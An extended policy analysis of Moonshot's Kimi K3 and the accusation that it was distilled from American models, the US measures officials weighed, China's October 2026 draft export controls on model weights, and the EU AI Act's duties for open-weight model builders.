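On July 21, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government was finding "watermarks" of American language models on many Chinese ones, and threatened sanctions against companies that had built their models on theft. The next day, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot by name. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports his two claims.

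Kratsios said Moonshot had used distillation to build Kimi K3, training it on the answers of Anthropic's Fable model. He described an internal platform that distilled American models on a large scale and switched between access methods to avoid detection. He also said Moonshot had bought servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used such chips in Thailand, probably for training. The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies.

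Moonshot denied distilling Kimi K3 from other models and credited its own innovations. Neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly responded about the chips by late July, according to *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whom Just Security quotes, objected that the dates don't fit. Because of the June export order, the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only about 18 days when Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In that time Moonshot would have had to collect the answers, train on them and test the result. It could conceivably have done some late fine-tuning on Fable's answers, but that can't account for most of what a model of this size can do. Lambert's argument is good against the charge about Fable 5, but it doesn't rule out that Moonshot copied older Claude models, which had been available for much longer.

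The Decoder thinks the test results support the accusation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain a lot of programming and very little hacking. A model trained on it would do well on general benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench, as Kimi K3 did. But Epoch AI's measurements show that open models generally trail further in hacking than in other work, and a builder that cared more about coding customers would produce the same pattern. Kimi K3.1 Pro's strong hacking results a few months later also suggest that Moonshot had other ways to improve its models' hacking.

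The watermarks Bessent cited would be stronger evidence if outsiders could examine them. A model can pick up another model's phrasing from web pages that quote the other model's output, so a resemblance alone doesn't prove that a company copied on purpose.

Even if Moonshot did use Claude's answers, it isn't clear what the offence was. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) points out that every AI laboratory uses distillation, often on its own models, and that any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data. He wants the government to punish industrial-scale fraud rather than distillation itself. He also argues that distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe, and that Moonshot itself developed its method for running swarms of AI agents. Preventing the copying would therefore slow Chinese builders but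 not stop them.

Just Security favors leaving the matter to the International Trade Commission, a US agency that can block imports that infringe a patent, copyright or trade secret. One advantage is that Anthropic would have to present evidence and Moonshot could reply. But this remedy is slow for a model that may be out of date within months, and customs officers have no obvious way to stop a download.

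### The measures that officials considered

Officials had been considering action on Chinese open models before Kimi K3 appeared. Semafor reported in July that a senior White House official had not ruled out further executive action. After the announcement, officials discussed several measures, which would have applied to different people.

| Measure | Whom it would bind | Effect on copies already downloaded | Outcome by December 2026 |
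|---|---|---|---|
| Adding Moonshot to the Entity List | Companies that supply it with American technology | None | Not among the firms listed in November |
| Sanctions | Mainly Americans who do business with Moonshot | They keep working, but paid hosting could become illegal | Threatened, with none announced |
| Liability for hosting Chinese models | American hosting companies | Hosts might remove theirs, while private copies remain | Discussed, with no order announced |

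The Entity List names foreign companies and organisations that cannot receive certain American technology unless the supplier gets a licence. The Commerce Department was formally investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms were getting advanced American chips, and could have listed Moonshot as a result, according to The Information's *Nvidia Shares Are Priced For Everything To Go Wrong*. Listing Moonshot would make its next model harder to train, but would not by itself forbid Americans to download Kimi K3. It is the only one of the three measures aimed at future releases.

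By mid-October the government had listed no Chinese builder of open models over distillation, as Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*. This doesn't mean officials had cleared Moonshot. Reuters described a backlog in June, when at least 75 Chinese entities, some of them in AI, had gone through the committee that decides on listings but the Commerce Department had not published their names (Freifeld, 2026).

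In November the Commerce Department added seven firms in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List, including the chip-server company Megaspeed and, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), a subsidiary of Alibaba. The department cited a significant risk that the firms would divert advanced chips. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department didn't say in the rule that any diversion had happened. Anyone supplying these firms now needs a licence for every item covered by US export rules, and the department will normally refuse it. By listing firms in third countries, the government can restrict Chinese builders' computing power without having to prove that any of them copied a model.

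To restrict commercial dealings in Chinese models, officials considered declaring a national emergency under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The law lets the president block transactions with foreigners. Moonshot's licence would make such sanctions more effective, because a large American host needs an agreement with Moonshot, and sanctions could forbid it to sign one or to pay. They would have little effect on someone who runs a private copy and has no further dealings with Moonshot. Sharma adds that a ban on downloading may not be lawful.

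The proposed order on hosting would have made American companies liable for offering Chinese models. Few people can run Kimi K3 themselves, so the order would have affected a much larger share of its users than of the users of a model that fits on a laptop. But customers could have switched to a foreign host, or to Moonshot's own service, where their prompts would go to a company in China instead of one in the United States. A criminal could have done the same, or rented servers and loaded the model onto them.

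Other ideas were less developed. *Just Security* mentions warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, disclosure requirements, and summonses to hostile congressional hearings. Such informal pressure might persuade a bank to avoid Chinese models without any new law, but it would do little to deter an attacker. Another suggestion was to apply export controls to what American companies acquire from abroad. *Just Security* calls this puzzling because those controls normally apply to what leaves the country.

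None of the measures would stop people outside the United States from using the model. In July, Uko (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make an outright ban almost impossible to enforce even within the United States. An attacker in a third country could keep using Kimi K3 against American hospitals, while those hospitals' security staff would have to stop using it. A ban would therefore be a poor defence against hacking, one of the reasons officials gave.

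### Limits on what the government itself uses

Congress has restricted only the government's own purchasing and use of Chinese models, according to Sharma. The defence bill of December 2025 ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. Other limits cover federal contracts and devices owned by state governments.

Such rules are much easier to enforce because an agency knows who manages its computers and can inspect them. It can also cancel a contract if a supplier breaks the rules. An agency can't avoid the rules by keeping a downloaded copy, because they require it to delete that copy and apply to any new one.

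The limits protect the government from hidden flaws in a model and from sending sensitive data to a Chinese service. They don't protect anyone from criminals who use DeepSeek, and they leave private companies free to build on Kimi K3. An agency that bans a cheap model also has to pay for a more expensive one or use a weaker one.

### Who wanted what

The Trump administration wanted American open models to succeed and exempted them from its safety reviews. It also wanted to punish Chinese companies that took American technology. Kimi K3 made it hard to do both, because many American companies liked the Chinese models. CNA's *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that many companies preferred them to more powerful but more expensive models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

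On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The letter concedes that open weights carry risks but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. On distillation, it asks for targeted legal remedies against unlawful copying rather than sweeping limits on the technique.

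The letter never mentions China or Kimi K3. This helped it attract a wide group of signers, but it also let them avoid the harder question of whether a Chinese model carries risks that an American one doesn't. Most of its arguments concern the benefits of open weights in general, and the government could accept all of them and still restrict Moonshot.

The signers had different commercial reasons. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said American companies should "absolutely" use Chinese models that cost less than American ones. Microsoft rents out computers on which customers can run models from many builders. Meta publishes its own models and might fear that restrictions on Chinese weights would later spread to American ones.

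Builders of closed models disagreed with one another. OpenAI and Google signed the letter after its first publication, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic said it opposed a blanket ban on open weights but wanted to stop companies in an authoritarian state from distilling American models. It also supported safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. *Just Security* suspects that this would conveniently eliminate Anthropic's main open competitors. Anthropic does have an interest in that outcome, but it would also bear the cost of the tests it proposed, and it has a legitimate complaint if someone is copying its models.

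Although OpenAI signed, its head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", arguing that a company has less reason to spend billions on a frontier model if a free one soon matches it. The International Center for Law & Economics replied that he misunderstood how markets create value. Ball's concern resembles Bostrom's about forced sharing, and it is plausible for a builder that sells only access to its model. But Moonshot's rising revenue shows that a company can sell access to a model it has also published, and the American laboratories kept investing heavily through 2026.

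Companies that use the models mostly care about price and choice. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers on December 2 to preserve that access, citing lower costs across many industries. A sudden ban would force these companies to rebuild products. A slower rule, such as requiring models to pass a security test before hosts can sell them, would hurt them less. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, also rejects both a ban and ignoring the security risks.

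### Dependence on the next release

Sharma thinks both sides in Washington pay too much attention to the model file. Moonshot can't take back a downloaded copy of Kimi K3, but that copy will become outdated. A government or company that has built its services on Kimi will want the next version, and only Moonshot can supply it. Sharma therefore thinks the power lies in "being the supplier everyone must return to".

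She draws a comparison with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone network equipment. American officials feared that Huawei's equipment contained hidden ways to spy, though there is no publicly confirmed case of the Chinese state using one. Even so, depending on the equipment proved expensive. Congress first provided $1.9 billion to remove Chinese equipment from rural American networks, then had to add about $3 billion, and the work was still unfinished six years later.

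An open model's weights are free, but leaving the model similarly becomes more expensive as people build skills, products and hardware around it. Engineers learn one family's tools, and companies fine-tune its models on their own data. The model may also lead customers to other products. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to bring customers to its cloud service. In 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips, and eight Chinese chipmakers had its latest model running on the day it came out in spring 2026.

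The comparison has limits, which Sharma partly accepts. Moving a Chinese model to American chips still takes only days. Builders in Southeast Asia deliberately build on both American and Chinese models, and a ministry that can retrain its system on an American model next quarter isn't very dependent on a Chinese one. Replacing a telephone network means replacing thousands of machines on towers, whereas a company can often replace a model by changing software and repeating its tests. The buyer can also choose among several competing Chinese builders. Dependence is therefore still a prediction, though a reasonable one. The best evidence for it would be that switching is becoming slower or more expensive, which nobody has measured well.

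If Sharma is right, an American ban on Kimi K3 would leave most of the problem unaddressed, since the countries most likely to become dependent are outside the United States. She recommends that the United States offer them good open models and affordable computing and financing. This would cost money, and the companies with the best American models have little reason to give them away. Nvidia comes closest to offering this because it profits from selling chips, but its customers would then depend on Nvidia.

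Limits on chips affect the next release more directly. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports that in November both the US government and American AI companies were restricting methods that Chinese builders had long used to develop their models. In October Anthropic had made it harder for customers to extract Claude's reasoning by altering earlier parts of a conversation. If such steps delay Moonshot's next model, they make it harder for the company to keep customers, but they also leave those customers with an older model for longer.

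Beijing could also interrupt the supply, as it is reportedly considering export controls on the weights of Chinese builders' most advanced models. Foreign users would keep the copies of Kimi K3 they already have but might not be allowed to download its successors.

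## China's draft export controls on model weights

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on the country's most advanced AI models. Under the draft, publishing a model's weights would be one of the easiest ways to export it, so foreign companies that build on Kimi or DeepSeek have less reason to worry about future versions than it first appeared. The controls would affect private deals more, such as giving an unpublished model to a foreign customer.

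### Why Chinese builders publish their weights

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, and a month later OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* describes how Chinese laboratories then hurried to develop language models, many of them based on Meta's open models.

Chips are still scarce in China. Cheung and Wang (2026) report in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only 5% as much computing power as the United States. A builder needs chips both to train its next model and to answer customers' questions. If it publishes a model's weights, other companies can run the model on their own hardware, so the builder loses some income but reaches users it could not have served.

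Openness also brings publicity, which can help start-ups find investors and staff. Graham Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that other Chinese start-ups learned this from the attention DeepSeek received in early 2025. Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, but the company switched to open releases after DeepSeek's success. Li Zixuan, a product director there, said another reason was that Americans were unwilling to send their data to a Chinese company's servers: "people just don't accept your API". They can run the model themselves if they have the weights.

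These reasons are weaker for a large company with its own cloud business. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba sold Qwen 3 Max only as a hosted service. In January 2026, Chinese media described a dispute between Alibaba's engineers, who wanted to publish everything, and managers who cared more about revenue. Alibaba went back to publishing its top models with Qwen 3.8, but like Moonshot, it now wants a share of what outside hosts earn. Chinese builders could become less open for commercial reasons, regardless of what Beijing decides about export controls.

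### What Beijing gains and what it fears

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". He also called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that stays secure and controllable. Some observers took his call for openness as a full endorsement of open weights. Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, points to the remarks on risk and control and concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

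The government benefits from openness. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, which brings Chinese technology into products around the world. At the Shanghai conference, 29 countries became founding members of a Chinese-led World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to help developing countries with AI. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, expects countries that adopt Chinese models to accept the accompanying technical standards and rules. Domestic chipmakers can also adapt their products to a published model.

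Cheung and Wang also count offline use by Chinese agencies, banks and armed forces as a benefit, but such use doesn't require publishing the weights, since a Chinese builder could give them to the army privately.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown. People in China must verify their identity to reach large audiences online, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks hacking is a more plausible reason. A published model could help someone attack Chinese systems, and China's reputation would suffer if criminals caused a disaster with it. A demonstration that a model can help create a new pathogen might also alarm officials, though they could respond by requiring builders to filter their training data instead of banning open releases.

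Officials may also think they have time. The leading Chinese models are roughly six months behind the American ones, so American companies should run into new dangers first. Relying on this lag is risky, because a danger may become obvious only after Chinese builders have published models that share it.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing model weights has little effect on China's security, because few people have the hardware to run the largest models at a threatening scale and the United States already has better ones. This argument covers only harm to China. Someone who rents a Chinese model to attack a hospital in another country may pose no threat to China's security. Like the state in the invented example that ignores harm abroad, Beijing could welcome a release that leaves the world worse off.

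### The consultations of summer 2026

Chinese officials were discussing limits before Kimi K3 appeared. On July 7, Reuters reported that they had met AI companies to talk about restricting exports of the most advanced models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) names Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai among these companies. According to RANE's *China Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026), the limits could have applied to both open and closed models. Officials also raised the idea of treating the theft or leak of AI technology as a national security offence, and of restricting the funding of AI start-ups.

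OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* summarises a Financial Times report from the same month. The commerce ministry had asked companies about limiting foreigners' downloads of weights and the transfer of training data abroad, while letting foreign customers use the models as hosted services. It also wanted to stop Western companies from acquiring China's best technology and start-ups.

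A recent example of such an acquisition was Meta's deal to buy Manus, which makes AI agents. Manus moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in the summer of 2025, and that December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. China's planning agency prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus said in August that the deal was over. In the view of the Chinese magazine Nanfengchuang, the case was a major reason for the new export rules.

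TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reports that people in the industry warned regulators about the effects of tighter controls. They had reason to object, because a limit on foreign downloads would take away the users, fame and trust that companies hope to gain by publishing model weights.

Their objections seem to have worked. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, reports that officials began preparing the draft in the first half of the year and kept revising the AI entries. Two lawyers who took part told it that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. An account so close to the state will naturally describe the process favourably, but the change in policy supports the lawyers. In July officials were considering limits on foreign downloads, and in October they promised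 almost immediate licences for open releases.

### Announcement No. 48

The October 16 proposal is a joint announcement by the two ministries, published by the Ministry of Commerce (2026) as Announcement No. 48. Its two parts have different legal effects.

China's draft export controls would add 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and five biomedicine. The ministries invited comments until November 15, and the additions have no force until the ministries adopt a final version.

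The other part took effect at once. Anyone who wants to export a technology on the draft list must first register on the commerce ministry's website. This applies to selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, or letting a foreign person or company take control of its owner. The ministry can add other situations by notice. The registration requirement also covers exports that had begun but were not complete by October 16, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.

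For large models, the draft restricts the core technology if a model meets any one of three tests:

- The builder used at least 10²⁶ operations to train it, the same number the United States chose for closed models in its short-lived rule of 2025.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- Its abilities rank among the top ten in the world.

A model of any size also needs a licence if its builder trained it on "important data", a category in Chinese data law. The draft bans the export of models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) lists similar rules for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents above a set performance level need a licence, and the draft bans exports of those built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work.

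Two entries in the draft deal directly with hacking. One bans exports of technology for using AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and the other restricts exports of technology for using AI to find software flaws. Read broadly, the entries could cover almost any model that programs well, since such a model can do both to some extent. The ministry's promises to open-source developers suggest that it has specialised tools in mind.

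In CCTV News' *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry's spokesperson explained how the rules would apply to different kinds of export. The table shows how they would apply to a model on the restricted list.

| What the builder does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Offers the model abroad through an app, a website or an API | No export licence |
| Offers a small version that runs on the user's own device | No export licence |
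| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar easing possible |
| Installs unpublished weights on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Passes on weights that are already public | No export licence |

The draft rules do not cover hosted services because the weights never leave the builder's control. The June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by contrast, cut foreigners off from a hosted service.

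### A builder that wants to publish

Suppose a Chinese builder has an unpublished model with 1.2 trillion weights. Training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model ranks eighth in the world. It is well below both numerical thresholds, but its rank alone puts it on the draft list. The builder has to work this out itself, because the ministry leaves that judgment to exporters.

If the builder wants to publish the weights before the new catalogue takes effect, it registers first. The announcement contains no approval step, so the builder can upload the file once it has registered. The form has fields for the recipient, the destination country and the expected price, which suit a sale to one customer much better than a file that anyone can download. None of the form's main items concerns safety tests.

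After the catalogue takes effect, the same release will need a licence. The ministry promises an automatic one for open-source releases and says companies will be able to export almost as soon as they report. An automatic licence normally leaves officials little room to refuse, so in practice the builder would still decide whether to release the model. The main exception is a model trained on core data, which the builder could not export.

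Once the weights are online, they count as public technology and the controls no longer apply. A company in Brazil can copy, alter or host the model without Beijing's permission. The builder's next model counts as a new technology and has to go through the procedure again, and training methods the builder has kept secret can remain under control. Officials' last chance to keep the weights in China is therefore just before publication, when the draft gives them very little discretion.

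If the builder instead wants to install the unpublished model on the servers of one Brazilian bank, it will need an ordinary licence, which officials can refuse. It could avoid the licence requirement by publishing the weights first. The American rule of 2025 had the same oddity.

### Which models meet the tests

Nanfengchuang lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 as existing models with more than 2 trillion weights. The weights of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max are already public, so the draft would not restrict them. ERNIE 5.0 is closed, and Baidu would need a licence to install it on a foreign customer's servers.

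DeepSeek V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion weights but meets the ranking test, according to the magazine. It too is already public. Kimi K3 also meets the test, since AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined benchmarks.

Nanfengchuang names no model that meets the computing test. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of weights a model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens in its training text. A model that uses 100 billion weights per token and trains on 40 trillion tokens has an estimated total of 2.4 × 10²⁵, less than a quarter of the threshold. Many large models use only a small share of their weights at a time, so such a model could have 3 trillion weights in total and meet the size test but not the computing test.

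The size test is easy to apply, but a builder could avoid it by stopping at 1.9 trillion parameters. The ranking test is harder to avoid but much harder to apply, because builders can choose among many benchmarks that rank models differently. A Chinese model might be sixth if a ranking lists each company's best model, and fifteenth if it lists every version of Claude and GPT separately. A model can also drop out of the top ten between the end of training and its release because competitors have published better ones.

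For the same reason, rank is a poor measure of danger. If all models improve, next year's twentieth-place model may be better at hacking than today's leader, yet rank too low to meet the test. A fixed threshold for dangerous abilities, like the one OpenAI used for gpt-oss, would avoid this problem.

### The first registrations

On October 22, six days after the announcement, Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese builder, had completed their registrations and could go ahead with open releases and overseas licensing. MiniMax's registration covers some recent models and some unreleased ones, according to Cailianshe's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026). Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

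It is less clear what DeepSeek registered. Headlines in Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) show that DeepSeek had published DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models, on October 20. The registration may have covered this software, a model or both.

The two cases show that registration can be quick and that officials didn't use it to halt open releases in general. They are weak evidence of how officials would treat a model they considered dangerous. Reports that two well-known companies had registered also helped the government calm foreign customers. An analyst told Cailianshe that many of these customers had been waiting because they were unsure about the legal risk of using Chinese models. The founder of a start-up that sells abroad said companies used to have to guess what the rules allowed, so they were often cautious.

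The comment period closed on November 15, and the next legal step is a final catalogue, for which the ministry has no published deadline. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* describes how the ministry put an earlier revision of the same catalogue, on battery materials and gallium, into force after consulting the public. That revision took from January to July 2025. At that pace, the AI controls would take effect in spring 2027. Companies must keep registering until the controls take effect.

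### Safety or industrial advantage

The ministry gives safety as its first reason for the AI entries. It warns that terrorists, criminals or other hostile groups could use AI that writes and alters malicious code to attack power grids or defence systems. The biomedical part of the list also supports this explanation, since it bans exports of techniques for genetically modifying disease-causing microbes (Yicai Global, *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 2026).

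Some Chinese scholars want stricter rules for open weights. Huang Li has proposed a list of models that builders would be barred from publishing, including any whose weights would help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Chen Bing of Nankai University would require security assessments for frontier models and keep the most sensitive technology from becoming open-source. Like Chen's plan, the draft has several levels of control, but it defines the banned models by their training data and the banned agents mainly by their users. A model that is good at designing weapons could therefore still qualify for an automatic licence if its builder used no core data.

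Most of the design makes more sense as protection for Chinese industry. The ranking test covers whatever is most advanced, and the ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are out of date. The catalogue also includes solar manufacturing, in which China leads the world. Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, told Global Times that the catalogue helps prevent foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced technologies (*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026). The registration duty applies when a foreign buyer takes control of a Chinese company, as Meta tried to do with Manus.

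There is less evidence that Beijing wants the controls as a bargaining tool. The ministry says they are not aimed at any country, but it promises easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which gives countries a reason to join. Beijing could also delay licences for American customers in a future trade dispute, but this threat would be weak while anyone can download the best Chinese models for free.

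Kimi K3.1 Pro was an early test of the safety explanation. Webster had asked in August whether Chinese officials would accept the spread of a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. In November, with the registration duty in force, Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, which was about as good at hacking as Mythos 5. Officials may not have known how good it was before AISI published its results in December. They may also have been satisfied with Moonshot's filtering of the training data, which it announced eight days after the draft appeared. Moonshot must have started that work earlier, though reports of the government's plans had been circulating since July.

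Webster notes that Beijing can prevent a Chinese company from publishing weights, by legal or other means, whenever it wants to, so it did not need a new catalogue to stop Moonshot. The draft would make it easier to block releases routinely, because officials would only have to replace the automatic licence for open releases with a case-by-case review.

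## The EU AI Act: duties on the builder instead of a ban

The European Union lets companies publish weights without even an automatic licence like China's, but its AI Act, in force since August 2024, places duties on any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. Foreign companies such as Moonshot and Meta therefore face the same rules as Mistral. De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, points out that putting a model on Hugging Face is enough to trigger these duties.

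A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and took more than 10²³ operations to train, which is typical of a model with a billion weights. The Commission is the EU's executive body, and its AI Office enforces the rules for these models.

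### Lighter duties for open models

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties. A builder must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build products on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. A builder outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

Builders of free and open-source models need only the copyright policy and the summary. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They can keep the training data and code secret, so the Act defines open source more loosely than programmers normally do.

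The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny the relief to models whose builders charge for commercial use, as PPC Land reports. gpt-oss should qualify under its Apache 2.0 licence, but Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because its licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the law differently.

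### The loss of that relief

A model with "systemic risk" gets no exemption for being open. The European Commission's *Article 51* page explains that this category covers models with "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 104*, a passage from the Act's preamble, adds that an open licence is not enough to exempt such a model.

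Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the threshold. gpt-oss-120b is probably below it. Its training took 2.1 million chip-hours, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations if each chip did about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The Act would then not presume a systemic risk in gpt-oss-120b, the one frontier open-weight model whose builder had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release.

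Training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, and it becomes less reliable as builders learn to train better models with less compute. So the Act lets the Commission designate a model below the threshold, and lets the builder of a model above it argue that the model doesn't match the most advanced ones. The Commission must also change the threshold when technology makes that necessary.

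### Before and after publication

The duties for systemic-risk models come mainly from Article 55 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes how to meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a builder that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in some other adequate way.

| Stage | What the builder must do | What changes if the weights are public |
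|---|---|---|
| During training | Notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ operations (Article 52) | Nothing |
| Before publication | Test the model, including with simulated attacks (Article 55) | Attackers can alter the model, so the original version's results are not enough |
| Before publication | Reduce systemic risks (Article 55) | Filters and account bans protect only the builder's own service |
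| Before publication | Protect the weights from theft (Article 55) | The duty loses its purpose on publication |
| At publication | Have the documentation, copyright policy and data summary ready (Article 53) | Nothing |
| After publication | Track and report serious incidents and possible corrections (Article 55) | The builder can't see private use |
| After publication | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model if the Commission orders it (Article 93) | Existing copies keep working |

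Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act* reproduces the notification rule. A builder usually plans its computing budget months ahead, so it should know early that a model will pass the threshold. The Commission can then ask questions while the weights are still private.

The Code's safety chapter calls for protections that withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, and for builders to take their release plans into account. This standard is hard to meet for an open-weight model because, as the Deep Ignorance experiment and later work showed, no known defence survives both fine-tuning and dangerous text supplied by the user. A builder can still comply by showing that even an altered version would be too weak to cause severe harm, as OpenAI tried to show for gpt-oss.

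The security duty fits open models better. Under the Code, a builder must protect a model's weights until it publishes or securely deletes them. The duty does not cover a model less capable than one already available for download. The short-lived American export rule of 2025 applied the same reasoning to closed models.

Reporting incidents is harder. The Code gives builders as little as two days after learning of their model's involvement to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The builder of a hosted model can search its logs. DeepSeek could have learned from the FBI's alert that attackers using Artex preferred its models, but it has no record of what a private copy did. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code acknowledges how hard monitoring is after an open release. The Code therefore puts more weight on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to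 the companies that use the model.

If a tester finds a dangerous fault after publication, the builder can't correct the copies people already have. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) lists recall as an enforcement tool, but recalling an open-weight model can only mean removing the file from places the builder or a cooperative host controls.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

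Someone who fine-tunes a model normally takes on none of these duties. The Commission treats them as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computing used to train the original.

Suppose a builder trained an open-weight model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The limit for modifiers is then 10²⁵. A hospital that adapts the model with 3 × 10²² operations uses a thousandth of the original amount and stays far below the limit. A company that continues training with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations uses 40% of the original amount and becomes a provider. Its general documentation only has to cover its changes and the new data it used, but it would also have safety duties because the original model has systemic risk.

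According to Mondaq, a modifier that doesn't know how much computing the original model took uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10²² for any other.

The rule spares small companies paperwork, but it does not cover the modifications that matter most for misuse. At $2 per chip-hour and the chip speed assumed above, reaching 10²⁵ operations would cost about $14 million. An attacker with a million dollars for computing, the minimum budget assumed in OpenAI's gpt-oss study, could afford about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 2.4% of the computation used to train the model in this example. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that. Someone who posts a version without safeguards may break other laws, but the Commission's rule does not make them responsible for it as a model provider. The original builder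 has to anticipate such versions before release, but nobody has a duty under these rules to monitor them afterwards.

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Several signatories publish open-weight models.

Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese builder is on the list of signatories either, so it lacks DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, which have published many of the most capable open models.

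A second code, on labelling AI-generated content, can be confused with the first. Zhang Ying (2026), in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by August 2026, this time including Meta but again no Chinese model builder. Zhang suggests that Chinese companies did not sign because they feared that promoting open weights in Europe might encourage Beijing to restrict exports. That fear should have eased since October, when Beijing promised automatic licences for open releases.

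A builder that refuses to sign is still bound by the Act. The Act's duties began on August 2, 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. Models on the market by then, such as Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Kimi K3 and Muse Spark Open came later, so they don't get the extra time.

### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and take models off the market. It can also fine a builder up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A start-up with a turnover of €200 million could therefore face a fine of up to €15 million rather than €6 million.

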